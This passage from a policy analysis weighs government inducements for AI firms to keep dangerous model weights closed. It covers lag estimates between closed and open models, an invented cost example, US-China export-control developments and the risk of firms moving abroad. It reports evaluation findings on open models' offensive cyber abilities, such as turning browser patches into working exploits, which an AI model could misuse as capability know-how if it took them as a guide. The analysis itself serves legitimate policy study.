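| Epoch AI | October | Cyber skills of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI, in EconoTimes | October | Cyber skills of GLM-5.3 | about 4 months |
| Raschka | December | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
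| Raschka | December | General ability of Ergo | 177 days |

Estimates of the lag differ partly because they cover different skills. Epoch AI found a longer lag in cyber skills than in general ability, so a general index may understate how long a dangerous skill stays closed. The choice of test also matters, since Epoch AI and CAISI studied the same model and their estimates were two to three months apart. AISI's own results also vary by test. It trusts its network attack results less because it has only a few simulated networks, and because a model that gets stuck may be bad at long plans rather than at hacking. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against comparing models from several years on a single set of benchmarks, because every benchmark "is a product of a particular era."

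Researchers also use different start and end dates to measure how far open models lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on the day Moonshot published its weights and 93 days behind on December 3. Raschka's measure grows by one day each day until someone publishes a better open model. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on August 14 and posted the weights two weeks later, so a researcher who uses the launch date gets a shorter lag.

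For a model that might help criminals break into computers, a delay of four to seven months is a reasonable planning range. The government would get a shorter delay from a firm whose model trails the frontier. If B's model is two months behind the best closed models and foreign open models are five months behind them, B's promise to keep its weights closed delays open access to that capability by three months.

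### What the five inducements buy

The figures for the five inducements in the invented example can be added together. Each is what the inducement would be worth to one firm over two years.

| Inducement | Value to each firm |
|---|---|
| Procurement preference | $60 million |
| Liability cap | $75 million |
| Discounted computing time | $100 million |
| Security assistance | $60 million |
| Launch 30 days sooner | $120 million |
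| Total | $415 million |

Firm A would give up $600 million by keeping its weights closed, so it refuses the bargain. Firm B would give up $300 million and accepts. Firm C also accepts, though it would have kept its weights closed anyway. B and C receive a total of $830 million in benefits, but the bargain changes only B's decision.

A is then free to publish. If its model is as dangerous as B's, the deal achieves no delay. If only B's model has the dangerous ability and a comparable foreign model appears after four months, the state has bought four months of delay at more than $200 million a month.

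A release clause, which ends both sides' obligations when a comparable model appears, would cut the bill. If that happened after four of the 24 months, the bill would still be more than a sixth of the full amount, because B and C each get the whole $120 million benefit of a faster launch near the start. If the other four benefits build up evenly, each firm would also have received about $49 million from them by month four. The total for both firms would be about $338 million, or $85 million a month.

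Even B's acceptance depends on generous estimates. On less favorable assumptions, the procurement preference is worth $34 million, security help $20 million and a faster launch $40 million. The whole package then comes to $269 million, and B refuses it. Only C signs, and it would have kept its weights closed anyway.

The government could persuade all three firms by spending another $185 million in cash to win over A. That would bring the benefits to $1.43 billion, or about $1 billion if officials leave C out. But the foreign model would still appear in month four.

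### What defenders could do in four months

AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as a window in which defenders can prepare. A government could use that window to give software makers and security teams early access to B's closed model, so they could search widely used programs for flaws, write fixes and get customers to install them.

Installing the fixes may be the slowest part. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did so for six releases, at about $1,000 each. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw is, so defenders need to shorten the delay between writing a fix and delivering it. Browser makers can update most users within days, but hospitals and water utilities often run equipment they can update only during planned maintenance, and four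 months may not be enough for them.

In 2026, defenders had less than five months before an open model nearly matched Anthropic's closed model Claude Mythos Preview in cyber capability, according to Anthropic tests cited by EconoTimes. AISI recorded one of its largest jumps in cyber capability with Mythos Preview in April, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August. In the tests, GLM-5.3 completed an attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. On another set of tasks, it took full control of a program in 4 percent of trials, compared with 6 percent for Mythos Preview. Z.ai said the model's cyber skills had advanced faster than it expected, so even the foreign developer may not know how long defenders will have before an open model catches up.

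To decide whether the time is worth the price, let H be the damage the government expects if B's model becomes public now, beyond what attackers could already do with other models. Let s be the share of that damage that defenders can prevent with four more months of work. Leaving aside the smaller benefit of having the rest of the damage occur later, the deal is worth its cost if

sH > cost.

The table treats the benefits' value to the firms as the cost to the public, which is only roughly right.

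| Share of damage prevented (s) | H must exceed, at $830 million | H must exceed, at $338 million |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | $16.6 billion | $6.8 billion |
| 20 percent | $4.2 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 50 percent | $1.7 billion | $0.7 billion |

A single bad cyberattack can cost billions of dollars, so the price could be reasonable if defenders are ready to use the time. It would be hard to justify if officials had no plan for giving defenders the model. In biology, by contrast, if defenses against a new pathogen take years to put in place, as Amodei argued, s is close to zero over four months, and the government would be paying almost entirely to postpone the danger.

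### A deal between states

A government that wants more than a few months could negotiate with other governments instead of with firms, or as well.

| | Bargain with domestic firms | Deal between states |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | One government and a handful of firms | At least two governments, each of which must then control its own firms |
| Courts | Can order repayment and sometimes block a release | None that can compel a great power |
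| Monitoring | The state's testers can examine a model before release | Anyone can see a release, but states must agree on which models are dangerous |
| Speed | Months, if officials already have the authority | Usually years |
| Coverage | Firms that accept | Every firm in the states that join, and none elsewhere |

States could monitor a ban on publishing weights more easily than most arms agreements, because weights that anyone can download can't be hidden the way a missile can. Agreeing on a test for which models are too dangerous to publish would be harder, because each side would have to tell the other something about what its models can do.

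The United States and China had not reached an agreement on open weights by late 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the two governments have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. In September they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents. The report mentions no commitment on open weights. The channel could help after an accident, and officials could raise open weights in the dialogue, but neither prevents a release.

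Other international efforts have different aims. In July, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. According to Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, it mainly offers developing countries access to models, so its members would have little reason to restrict open ones. The United States is building its own bloc, Pax Silica, to organize the supply of chips and AI among its partners and reduce their reliance on Chinese technology (Axios, *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, 2026). That bloc might eventually coordinate on weights, but it excludes China, whose developers publish the strongest open models.

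### What Beijing wants from open models

China has practical reasons to let its firms publish model weights. Its firms have far fewer advanced chips than their American rivals. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had 5 percent of America's computing power. Published weights let developers around the world improve Chinese models, and let Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to those models. Government offices, banks and the military can run the models offline on secret data. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, describes open development and rapid deployment as the core of China's approach.

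Chinese firms also have commercial reasons to release their models. A product director at Z.ai said that releasing models had made the company famous and brought in some business, and that Americans would not accept a paid service from a Chinese company that kept its models closed. But ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has held back one of its strongest models, Qwen 3 Max, to sell as a service.

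News emerged in the summer of 2026 that China might limit foreign access to its most advanced AI models. The Commerce Ministry had spent about a month discussing such limits with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Two people familiar with the talks said the limits might cover both closed and open models, and might apply only to future ones. Officials also discussed making the theft or leaking of AI technology an offense under the national security law, and restricting who could fund AI startups.

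They could draw on ideas that Chinese legal scholars discussed in May at a meeting convened by the Supreme People's Court. Chen Bing, a law professor, proposed that developers of basic open models should only have to file a notice. Frontier models would face a security assessment and export controls. Developers would withhold the models most important to national security or publish them only within strict limits.

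President Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 10 days after the talks became public. He urged countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing," which some listeners took as an endorsement of open weights. Webster thinks they overlooked half of the speech. Xi next stressed the need to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability," and he ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. Chinese policy documents had used the phrase about openness since 2017, before today's language models existed. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) also found both priorities in the speech and expects them to become harder to reconcile as Chinese models improve. Moonshot uploaded the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27, so the speech evidently did not stop releases.

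Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests could lead Beijing to restrict open models, but he doubts that fear of dissidents will, because the state already monitors the Chinese internet closely. By October, Fedasiuk (2026) was predicting in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* that China's most powerful models would probably not remain free to download.

On October 16, China's Commerce Ministry and Ministry of Science and Technology published draft export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026). The draft would prohibit exports of 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict exports of the other 26.

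- **Prohibited:** the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve critical infrastructure, defense or core government work. EconoTimes adds technology for generating or altering malicious code.
- **Restricted:** large models that an industry researcher called "important" rather than "core," and AI tools that help find software flaws.
- **Outside the controls:** remote use of a model through a website, app or programming interface, and technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers.

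The last exclusion leaves it unclear what happens when a developer first posts its weights. If posting them makes the technology public, developers can escape the controls by publishing, as they can under American export law. But the ministry also said it would simplify licensing for exports of open-source technology, which suggests some developers would need a license before they publish.

When EconoTimes reported on the draft catalog on October 22, the ministries had not issued a final version, though exporters already had to register some transfers in advance. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, before the consultation ended on November 15. Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times commentary, *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), argued that Beijing was not cutting off the supply but was making clear that it could. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Vivek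 Chilukuri of CNAS called the draft a sign of a "potential shift" in Beijing's long embrace of open models. Both readings fit the evidence so far. American officials should plan for continued Chinese releases, while preparing for Beijing to hold back a particularly dangerous model.

### Restraint without a treaty

Separate decisions in Washington and Beijing could still reinforce each other. Suppose, using invented dates, that B would publish a model today, a Chinese developer would publish a comparable one in month 4, and a developer in a third country would do so in month 14.

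| Who holds back | When the public gets the ability | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Today | None |
| American firms only | Month 4 | 4 months |
| Chinese firms only | Today | None |
| Both | Month 14 | 14 months |

China gains no time by holding back alone and the United States gains four months, but together they gain 14 months. Because each country's restraint gains much more time if the other also holds back, each has a reason to wait for the other to move first.

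The United States and China could start coordinating without a treaty. Since 1987, members of the Missile Technology Control Regime have applied a common list of controlled missile technology through their own export laws, without a binding agreement. For AI, Washington could announce that its payments to firms for keeping weights closed would continue only while no comparable foreign model was public. Beijing would then know that restraint by Chinese firms would help keep American models closed, because a comparable Chinese release would end the payments and free American firms to publish.

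Beijing already shows signs of imitating American controls. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) described the controls Beijing was considering in July as mirroring the American order against Anthropic's models. Chinese and American officials also worry about some of the same abilities. The draft would ban exports of technology for writing malicious code. Huang Li, a Chinese scholar whose research has state support, wants to forbid publishing any weights that could help someone make the components of chemical or biological weapons.

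But China's draft is mainly meant to stop valuable technology from leaving the country. It could block the release of a harmless model trained on sensitive data, yet allow the release of a model whose dangerous capabilities fall outside its categories. One option discussed at the May meeting was to restrict frontier models to domestic use. That would do little good if many Chinese companies held the weights, because any of them could leak a copy.

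Third countries could also end the delay. The European Union required open weights from the winner of its contest to train a frontier model, so it is publicly funding the kind of release that American firms would promise not to make. The fourteen-month figure for the delay is therefore only as reliable as the estimate of when such a project will catch up.

### Users who turn to foreign models

Critics of closure argue that it would cede the market for open models to China. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* describes policies that impede American open-weight developers as the greatest potential threat to the country's lead in AI. On this view, a bargain that persuaded American firms to withhold their best models could do more harm than good.

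Chinese open models have many users. Their downloads overtook those of American open models in 2025, and developers have made more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen, according to Cheung and Wang. CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* says that Qwen and DeepSeek's models dominate open-weight use worldwide. Governments build on open models too. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* covers 50 state-backed language model projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 that disclose how they build their models, 19 start from existing open weights and four combine that with training from scratch. Singapore's national program chose Qwen.

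When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, foreign developers quickly saw an opportunity. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and promoted it as a model without borders, Lawfare reports. The city of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised one as free of export-control risk. These announcements show what developers thought customers wanted, but not how many switched.

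Switching can be hard to reverse. A second article in Lawfare compares Chinese open models with the subsidized telecoms equipment that Chinese companies once supplied to Ethiopia. Ethiopia then needed years and a rival Chinese supplier to regain some control. A downloaded model creates less dependence than a phone network, because the customer can keep running it if the developer disappears. But the customer may still rely on the developer for new versions, and on the tools and cloud services that work best with the model.

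The evidence on adoption is a weaker objection to a narrow promise than critics suggest. Most of these users turned to Chinese models while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were keeping their best models closed for their own reasons, without being paid to. Price also attracted them. In AISI's tests, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Many customers want a cheap model for routine work, and a promise that covers only dangerous models would still let American firms publish models for that work.

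The promise would drive away some users who need the strongest open model available. During the four months before a comparable foreign model appears, they could choose only a weaker open model or a closed service. After that, the release clause would let B publish its own. Businesses choose their suppliers for years at a time, so the larger risk is that they build on Qwen, even while equally good American models are available, because they think Washington might pay American firms to stop publishing altogether. The government could reduce that fear by promising not to pay firms to keep models below the danger threshold closed.

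### Firms that move abroad

A developer that dislikes its government's rules might leave. China has already faced this. In April 2026 it ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI startup with Chinese founders, and it has investigated Manus and other firms that moved abroad for possible breaches of export law, according to the Straits Times report on the July talks.

An American firm would have less reason to leave the country over an inducement, because it can refuse the money and publish at home. Moving would also be expensive for a frontier developer, which depends on large data centers and researchers who may not want to emigrate. More likely, part of a firm would leave. Researchers could resign and start a company in a country that favors publication. B's contract could forbid them to take B's weights, but it would not stop them from building a new model there. B could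 also sell its model to a foreign partner that had not promised to keep the weights closed. The contract should therefore bind B's subsidiaries and any buyer of its models, and require B to return its benefits if one of them publishes the weights.

Foreign governments can compete for firms without asking them to move. If one offered B computing time worth $200 million for publishing its weights, staying closed would cost B $500 million, and the $415 million American package would no longer be enough to keep them closed.
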